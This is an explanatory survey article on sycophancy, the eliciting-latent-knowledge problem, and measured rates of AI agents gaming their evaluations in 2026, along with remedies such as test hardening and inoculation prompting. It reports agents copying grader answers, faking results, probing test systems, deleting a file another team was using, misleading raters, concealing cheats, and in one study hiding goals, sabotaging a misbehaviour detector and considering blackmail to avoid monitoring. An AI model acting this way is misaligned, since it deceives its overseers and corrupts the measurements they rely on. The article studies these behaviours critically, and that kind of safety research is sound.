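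More recent work suggests that there are two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. One kind is dropping an answer when the user objects. It was largely absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but present in every model afterwards. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as shaky ones, whereas a person reconsidering the evidence would give up the shaky ones more readily.

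Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program reading the outputs could identify the kind only 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly separable inside the network from the 14th layer on. The kinds were also found to rely on different parts of the network, which is probably better evidence that they are distinct, because perfect separation can be easy to get in a network with thousands of internal dimensions. If they are distinct, training a model out of one may leave the others in place.

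A model can also learn to convince raters who have no opinion beforehand. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using imperfect rewards like those that come from human judgement. People had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some answers about the passages cited invented evidence, and some programs became harder to read and check.

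The researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models got more answers right, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so people often marked themselves unsure. This supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the imperfect reward had taught the first models to exploit raters' weaknesses. It also shows that correct answers do not necessarily win approval, so a developer who selects for approval may reject the more accurate model.

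### The reporter that answers as you would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the general form of this problem. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might put a fake diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense know that the real diamond is gone. The problem is how to get the AI to report this latent knowledge.

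The obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train it on situations simple enough for them to be confident of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If the person is always right in training, the two give identical answers and score equally well. They differ when the system finds a trick that people can't detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

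Human labeling errors give the human simulator a further advantage. Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and get 50 wrong. The direct translator matches 9,950 labels, and the human simulator matches all 10,000, including the errors. In the earlier case, enough data could let a longer rule overtake a simple shortcut, because the shortcut made more mistakes. Here the direct translator appears to make more mistakes, so more data with the same kinds of error increases the simulator's advantage.

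The human simulator may also be easier to learn. The direct translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's, which could be very different and much more detailed. The simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, discusses cases where the simulator is much simpler and faster. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find plausible, so its answers would vary without being honest.

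Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with a story about someone who asks a language model for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and delights them by replying that their "outgroup", the people they already dislike, causes all problems.

One objection is that training does not simply select whichever reporter would score highest. The LessWrong discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* argues that rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, so a few wrongly graded answers need not turn an honest reporter into a dishonest one. This point is fair and fits the evidence that learners can settle on a behaviour that isn't the highest-scoring one. But it shows only that honesty could survive bad grading, and a developer would need a reason to expect that it will.

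Another objection is that the vault is unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues model the predictor and the human as tidy networks of probabilities, and they concede that real systems will be much messier. They reject any training strategy that fails in even one conceivable case, so their argument shows that the strategy could fail, not that it usually will. They also say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. A language model's concepts come largely from human writing, which might make honest translation easy, but that writing also makes it easy to predict what people will believe.

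### Which of these are password guesses?

Strictly speaking, a password guess is an answer given to win approval without understanding. The false birthday qualifies if training rewarded the model for guessing. If it comes straight from pretraining, it is closer to imitation, because no evaluator has yet rewarded the model for answering. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment also qualify, because the models learned to win approval for answers to problems they had not solved. A Potemkin definition resembles the nine-year-old Yudkowsky's "waves", a correct phrase that the speaker cannot use, if the model fails because it lacks the concept rather than having trouble recognizing rhymes.

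Sycophancy counts as guessing the password only when the model doesn't know the answer. A model that drops a firmly held correct answer because a user objects is more like a pupil who understands heat conduction but says whatever the teacher wants to hear. The human simulator, by design, isn't guessing either, because the system it reports on has already worked out that the diamond is gone. Rewarding abstention would not make either of them honest, because "I don't know" would also be false.

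## How often do current AI agents game their tasks, and when?

In tests published in 2026, some AI agents never gamed their tasks, while others did in about 80% of runs. Differences between the tests account for much of this range. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14% of runs in a July test and gamed its task in 50% of runs in an August test.

### What the evaluators measured

Evaluators can watch for rule-breaking while testing something else. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by asking a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, within limits on what it may attack and how. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI counts a run as cheating if the model exceeds those limits, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI gave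 each of five models 475 runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The lowest rate was 7.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models technical work such as cleaning data and searching logs. Thaman added no loopholes on purpose, but left grading scripts and related files where an agent could read them, as is common practice. The exploits included copying answers from those files, altering the measurement and faking the results of earlier steps.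 Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Other evaluators plant a shortcut and see who takes it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a flaw in the data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the row's 50 features, β·x is the part that an honest model can learn from them, and b is an offset that all of an entity's rows share and that is unrelated to the features. If the features contribute 1 and the offset is 3, an honest model predicts 1. An agent that averages the same entity's rows in the training data gets about 4, which is right. The trick works on the public test, which contains the same entities, and fails on a hidden test with new ones. On average, Prasad and colleagues'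 two judges, both language models, classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, programming and research. Each scenario contains bait that leads to a ready-made answer. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the instructions don't expressly forbid using the bait, but a model should be able to tell that doing so defeats the purpose of the task. In September, cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6.

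By October the CheatBench figures had changed. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists Grok at 78%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* includes Muse Spark 1.3 among the September models, all of which scored at least 48.2%, so its rate had fallen by at least nine points. Adding a better-behaved model to the list could explain the lower minimum but not this drop. Either CAIS had changed the test, the scoring or the software that ran the model, or Meta had updated the model under the same name. Until the cause is known, the two sets of figures should not be read as a trend.

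In December the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that counts how often AI agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

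An evaluator can avoid judging whether each pass was honest by setting tasks that can't be passed honestly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used programming tasks from an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which no program that follows the specification can pass the visible tests, so every pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of these tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

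For SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues report an agent's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the hidden ones, rather than how often it games the tests.

| Measurement (2026) | What counted as gaming | Opportunity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, May | Using leaked answers, faking steps, tampering with the measurement | Grading files within reach | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Zhao and colleagues, May | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Visible tests that check features separately | Gaps of up to 21 points on small programs and 100 on large ones |
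| AISI, July | Leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules | Whatever the model found during hacking tests | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, by model |
| Kouremetis, July | Passing with an answer found online or in the test system | Internet access and flaws in the test system | 37.1% of passes |
| Prasad and colleagues, August | Submitting a solution that depends on a planted flaw | Flaws in the data | 20.8% to 76.1% of runs, by model |
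| CheatBench, September, from Infobae | Using a ready-made answer | Bait that the instructions did not forbid | 48.2% to 81.5%, by model |
| CheatBench, October, from IT Brew | Taking a shortcut such as a hidden answer key | Planted shortcuts | 11% to 78% among the models named |
| Ghosh, November | Any pass | Tests that no correct program can pass | 1.7% to 21.7% of tasks, by model |
| Gray Swan, December, from iAfrica | Tampering, defeating the goal or crossing a boundary | 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

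### Why the rates disagree

Some of the definitions cover behaviour that is hardly gaming. Zhao and colleagues inspected programs with large gaps between their visible and hidden test scores and found that deliberate exploits were rare. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked separately but not together, which they accept was not deliberate. By contrast, an agent asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, stored the right outputs for the visible tests in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The database's 65-point gap and the compiler's 97-point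 gap are therefore different kinds of failure, although they look like different degrees of the same one.

A related objection to Prasad and colleagues' definition is that averaging an entity's past rows is a respectable method if future data will come from the same users or devices. In half the runs, the instructions were only to get the best score and didn't say that the method should work on new entities, which the hidden test used. In the other half, the prompt included a warning against overlapping entities and similar leaks, and the judges still classed 54.0% of runs as hacking, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Misunderstanding the purpose can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

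Evaluators also divide by different totals. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, and contrasts this with an audit from the US standards institute NIST, which found it in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. His models passed 41.5% of tasks on average and solved 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, still some 50 times the NIST figure. The studies also tested different models and defined cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman (2025), who work on AI evaluation at NIST, counted runs that solved a Cybench task with an online solution, and found three for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. Kouremetis also counted answers that models took from the testing system.

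How often agents cheat depends heavily on how tempting the shortcut is. AISI's models had to search for a way round the task, while CheatBench places one where models will come across it. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as preparing reports, according to Infobae. A model's average rate can therefore change a lot with the mix of tasks in the test. Some models behave consistently across tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has low rates of 2.8% in Ghosh's impossible tasks, 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios and 11% in the October version of CheatBench.

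A low rate can also mean that an agent barely tried. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in Prasad and colleagues' test, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the 79 runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, thinks that a task's general instructions and exact wording can also influence how often a model cheats. AISI tells the model the rules of its tasks, whereas in CheatBench the model has to infer that the bait is off limits. Ghosh found that adding one sentence could cut Sonnet 5.5's cheating by more than half.

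Evaluators miss some gaming. AISI used a language model to review each run and treats its rates as lower bounds. Ghosh used impossible tasks, where every pass is a cheat, which made it possible to measure how much a detector misses. In one set, a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules that looked for signs such as edited tests caught 27, so the rules alone would have given about half the true rate. Gaming is also harder to judge in some tasks than in others. On data with no pattern to find, Prasad and colleagues' two judges classed 11.7% and 21.0% of the same runs as hacking.

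Small differences between models are weak evidence that one games its tasks more often than another. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 60 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What gaming does to a measurement

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Sol exploited bugs in the testing environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

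The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats successfully on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the evaluator drops the four cheated tasks, the model has solved three out of six, or 50%, which puts its horizon at exactly 20 hours, though on very little evidence.

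Each of these choices can bias the estimate. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. Dropping the run removes the tasks on which the model was most inclined to cheat. For Sol, dropping the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate had a narrower but still wide interval of 5 to 40 hours.

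METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The evaluation was meant to provide evidence independent of the developer, but because of the cheating, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own figures.

Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. Kouremetis found that it inflated some models' pass rates by as much as five times, so a ranking by pass rate could put a frequent cheater above a more capable model. To prevent this, AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published results by hand, which takes time. To the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheats.

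### Training and reasoning effort

Reasoning models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests in eight settings whether this training makes gaming more common. In one, a customer-service agent is told to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a data-entry agent finds that one of its task files is empty, and can either report this or make up an answer that will pass an automatic check. The remaining settings involve programming problems with one incorrect test, an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement, and multiple-choice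 questions that reward the wrong answer.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models, each pairing a model with a version given further reinforcement learning. The later version gamed more in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a gaming rate of 10% would rise to between about 13% and 27%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training was on coding problems.

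Part of the increase may be due to greater ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and an agent has to be able to operate the tools before it can exploit them. We also can't tell from the comparison whether the models had been rewarded for particular exploits during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to gaming.

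Thaman compared two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 learned its final behaviour mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6% of its tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, a 23-fold difference. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational, because the models differ in their whole final stage of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared V3 with R1, a different DeepSeek reasoning model, and found an increase of only 56%. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size depends on the models and the test.

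Thaman also reports that R1-Zero gamed more than V3 in each of four families of tasks, but that breakdown is hard to interpret. The paper describes about 70 scored attempts per model in each family, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%. V3's reported rates, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are too low to be simple shares of those attempts. The overall comparison, based on about 275 attempts per model, is more reliable.

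Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to frequent gaming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also went through it, and Thaman found no exploits by either on the standard tasks. Thaman attributes this to the broader safety and helpfulness training that accompanied reinforcement learning.

Letting a model reason for longer affects gaming much less than training it to reason does. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, all six models with adjustable effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. More reasoning can apparently help a model find a loophole or reconsider using one.

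Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game their tasks more, as Rogero notes. AISI found no clear trend. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, while Hamin and Edelman report that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. In Ghosh's test, Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than either the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus. Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' gap includes honest failures to make features work together, which become rarer as models improve. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution, so greater ability can only help a model cheat. AISI concludes that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the details of its training, and not on capability alone.

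### Does harder work bring more gaming?

Thaman's benchmark tests the earlier prediction that gaming increases when honest work gets harder and the shortcut doesn't. It includes harder versions of its tasks, with more data, tighter time and memory limits, and extra checks, but the same available exploits. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, compared with 12 on the standard versions. All 13 models gamed more on the harder versions. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though an increase that small in a single model could be due to chance.

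A longer task also gives an agent more occasions to game, even if it is no more inclined to do so at any one of them. Suppose the chance of gaming is the same at every tool call. If a model games a share r of its 12-call tasks, it should game

1 − (1 − r)^(23/12)

of its 23-call tasks. For OpenAI's o1, which gamed 6.8% of the standard tasks, this gives 12.6%, and Thaman observed 12.4%. For R1-Zero it gives 24.9%, which is more than the observed 22.3%. Longer tasks are therefore enough to explain the increase in the models that gamed most. They are not enough for GPT-4o, which went from 0.9% to 4.1% when the formula gives 1.7%. The calculation is rough, because it uses one median for all the models, but it weakens the claim that difficulty itself made every model more willing to game.

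Thaman also linked tasks into chains and found that gaming rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so an honest agent can no longer verify that its work will pass before submitting it. This plausibly explains the rise, but each model attempted only five chains of each length.

Prasad and colleagues made honest work easier by giving agents more data. The judges classed 70.7% of runs as hacking when agents had 100 rows and 47.9% when they had 100,000. But the rate did not fall with more data in the task with overlapping entities. Prasad and colleagues suggest that looking up the entity remained the easiest way to get a high score in that task.

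Impossible tasks are the extreme test of the prediction, because honest work can't succeed at all. Hamin and Edelman report that some leading models cheated in most cases on ImpossibleBench. Yet Opus 5.5 cheated on only 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible tasks, so an agent with no honest way to pass may still accept failure. When Prasad and colleagues gave agents random data with no pattern to learn, the agents gamed the task at a rate of 16.3%. The rate was 82.5% in the task with overlapping entities, where honest work could achieve something. The judges were also more lenient on the random data, where they didn't count an agent as hacking just for looking at the answers.

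Ghosh's results are a cleaner test of how the shortcut's difficulty affects cheating. Half of the impossible tasks contained one wrong test, which an agent could satisfy by writing a special case into its program. The other half contained tests that contradicted each other, so no single special case would work. Neither kind could be solved honestly. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the first kind and on none of the second, even though the rules allowed it to edit the tests. The difficulty of the shortcut changed its behaviour, as the selection argument predicts.

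Repeated failure doesn't seem to be a strong predictor of cheating. When Ghosh compared 55 cheats with 305 other runs, the number of earlier failed attempts distinguished the two groups no better than chance. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the model wrote a special case for the faulty test into its first version of the program, before running any tests. In a CheatBench example that Infobae describes, by contrast, a Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein before it opened a file of another agent's designs. Ghosh's agents had less reason to struggle first, because they could see the faulty test from the start.

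Agents can also game a task when there is no easy shortcut. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) recounts how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went to considerable trouble to cheat.

### Do the models know?

An agent can show awareness that it is taking a shortcut without questioning whether the shortcut is valid. Prasad and colleagues had a language model examine the runs that both judges had classed as hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88% of their hacking runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs but still submitted the result.

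Thaman found a similar attitude in models' written reasoning. Where the reasoning was visible, 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit justification, usually that the exploit was efficient or that time was short. Such a model is more like the pupil who thinks the task is only to find the accepted answer than like the Hanoi rat catcher.

Other cases are harder to excuse. The Claude model that was designing a protein wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the other agent's file, and then read it. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and take it anyway. More often, the reasoning didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Missing reasoning limits what anyone can learn by reading a model's thoughts, but it isn't evidence of concealment.

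Asking models afterwards what they had done gave very different results in two tests. AISI's models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a misunderstanding. In Ghosh's test, models fully admitted cheating in all 55 cases when asked for a final report. One explained that its program passed only because it had written in the answer to one test. When not asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

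The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Ghosh asked a neutral question about what the model had changed and why, while AISI asked whether it had done anything suspicious or prohibited. A special case is also visible in the finished program, whereas an attempt to reach a forbidden system may leave no trace in the answer. Still, Ghosh's result shows that a model that doesn't mention its cheating during a task won't necessarily deny it later.

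A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. In only one of Ghosh's 570 transcripts without a warning about monitoring did the model remark that the task looked like a test, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found such remarks extremely rare. But the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. METR did observe GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its evaluation environment.

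METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a developer that can detect crude cheating has some chance of detecting worse. It said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Six months after Sol, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That may well be a real improvement, but METR thinks ruling out evasion would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing does not provide.

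## What reduces gaming, and what does each remedy leave open?

The simplest way to stop an agent from copying an answer file is to remove the file. Designers can also state more clearly what they want, change what training teaches, build agents that treat their reward as possibly wrong, or optimize less strongly for a high score.

### Making the shortcut harder

Thaman ran the same 13 models on ordinary and "hardened" versions of the benchmark. The hardened version limited which files agents could see, prevented them from editing the grading scripts, checked that they had completed each step, and randomised intermediate results. Exploit rates fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. Protecting the grading process reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. If those two measures block different exploits, they account for most of the total reduction.

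In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found an index meant for the grader in the task folder and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman hid the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

Across all the models, the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some agents, like o3, evidently had not needed the exploit. Others had gained nothing from theirs, because Thaman measured success on hidden data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was supposed to train a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed the script's check but failed the hidden one.

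These results fit the prediction that agents use a shortcut less when it gets harder. Ghosh's finding that Sonnet 5.5 stopped cheating when no single special case would satisfy the tests fits it too. But hiding a file removes a shortcut altogether, so a stricter test would leave the index in place and make it gradually harder to find. The fall is also weak evidence of what the agents would do if they found a new shortcut. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, and warns that the rules for detecting exploits may miss new ones.

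Held-out tests lower the score a shortcut gets but don't make the shortcut harder to take. The compiler that stored the answers to its visible tests in a table scored zero on the hidden ones. This protection weakens if developers use the hidden results to choose between versions of a system, because the hidden test then becomes part of the target. Hiding a check can also make an agent more likely to take a shortcut when it can no longer confirm its own work, as in the fifth step of Thaman's chains.

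Audits and retests do the same job for people. An audit deters a cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. If cheating is worth 10 to a manager and inspectors visit one clinic in 20, the penalty has to exceed 200. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner's *Freakonomics* (2005) reports that after Chicago retested suspicious classrooms in 2002 and dismissed some teachers, cheating fell by more than 30% the following year. That is a before-and-after comparison in one city, so other changes may have contributed.

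Benjamin Olken's "Monitoring Corruption" (2007) describes an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned that the government would certainly audit their project, up from the usual 4% chance. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the official accounts to measure how much money was missing. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. But officials in those villages also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which an auditor was less likely to punish, so some of the gaming had apparently shifted from the accounts to hiring.

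### Saying what is wanted

Some agents take a shortcut that nobody has told them to avoid. In the ordinary version of his hacking tests, Kouremetis gave models web access and did not forbid them to look up published solutions. He then tried two additions to the instructions. In the mild one, he told the model to exploit the real vulnerability and not to search for the answer. In the severe one, he listed the forbidden actions, warned that the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

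| Instruction | Attempts that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Mild | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The increase in honest solutions shows that some models had been cheating on tasks they could solve honestly. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved eight honestly. With the mild instruction, it cheated on two and solved 20 honestly.

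A few models seemed to get worse, but there is no good evidence that the instructions made any particular model worse. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on seven tasks with no instruction and on 16 with the mild one. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis estimates that chance alone could change a model's result by about four tasks. Gemini's increase was larger than that, but one such jump is not surprising among so many models.

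The instructions did change how models cheated. Cases involving web searches fell from 161 with no instruction to 25 with the severe one, while cases of probing the test system for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed the system before began to do so, although the severe instruction explicitly banned it. One possible reason is that looking around an unfamiliar machine is a normal part of hacking, so the line between legitimate work and cheating is less clear than it is for a web search.

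The severe instruction combined a clearer rule with a warning about monitoring, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched may cheat when it doesn't. In seven cases under the severe instruction, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Some tasks have no honest solution, and clearer instructions won't help an agent that still has to submit something. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* therefore tested letting models give up, much as a scoring rule can let them answer "I don't know". When the prompt in the data-entry setting told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell to 7% for xAI's Grok and below 3% for every other model. Permission to give up worked less well on programming problems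 with an incorrect test. Averaged over these settings, it greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, but left gaming by the other models unchanged or slightly higher.

The researchers also tried banning the specific exploit in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had gamed little to begin with. The bans nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a smaller effect on the programming problems. The researchers point out that they could target the bans unusually well because they knew which exploit each setting contained. Someone giving an agent ordinary work usually won't know this.

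### Permission to cheat

Training that rewards cheating can have effects well beyond the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they gave a model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be well behaved. When asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then replied that it wanted to help people. When asked to help with the study's code, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

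Researchers call this spread from a narrow kind of training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Further training on human ratings only partly corrected it. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, which would make the problem easy to miss. The full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a paper on such remedies, similarly warns that common interventions can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

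The remedy that worked best, known as inoculation prompting, was to state in the model's instructions during training that reward hacking was allowed. The model still learned to hack, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. Strict warnings against hacking produced the most misbehaviour. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in training Claude as a safeguard against hacks that it fails to detect.

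The usual explanation is that permission changes what the hack implies. Human writing associates cheating with dishonest people, so training a model to cheat may also strengthen other things that such people do. An invented example shows the logic. Suppose there are two characters a model could be playing, a rule-breaker and a well-behaved assistant, and that the rule-breaker starts with a probability of only 1%. The rule-breaker hacks 90% of the time. The assistant hacks 1% of the time when hacking is forbidden and 90% of the time when it is allowed. After one hack in defiance of a ban, the probability of the rule-breaker is

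(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%

After a hack that was allowed, the probability is still 1%, because both characters would have done the same thing. This is only an analogy, since training adjusts a network's weights and does not calculate these probabilities, but it suggests why a warning could backfire.

It also explains why warnings helped in Kouremetis's tests and did harm in Anthropic's. Kouremetis gave his instructions to models that had already been trained, and the tests didn't change them. Anthropic's warnings came during training, when a model that ignores the warning and gets the reward learns to break rules.

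### How well the permission result holds up

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently found the same effect. They described the available hacks to the open model Llama 3.3 70B, then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They measured misbehaviour in ten ways. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could invent a legal violation by a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misbehaviour across five training runs. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

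Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea in advance, so that later training would need no special instructions. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to that view when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. But when it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs.

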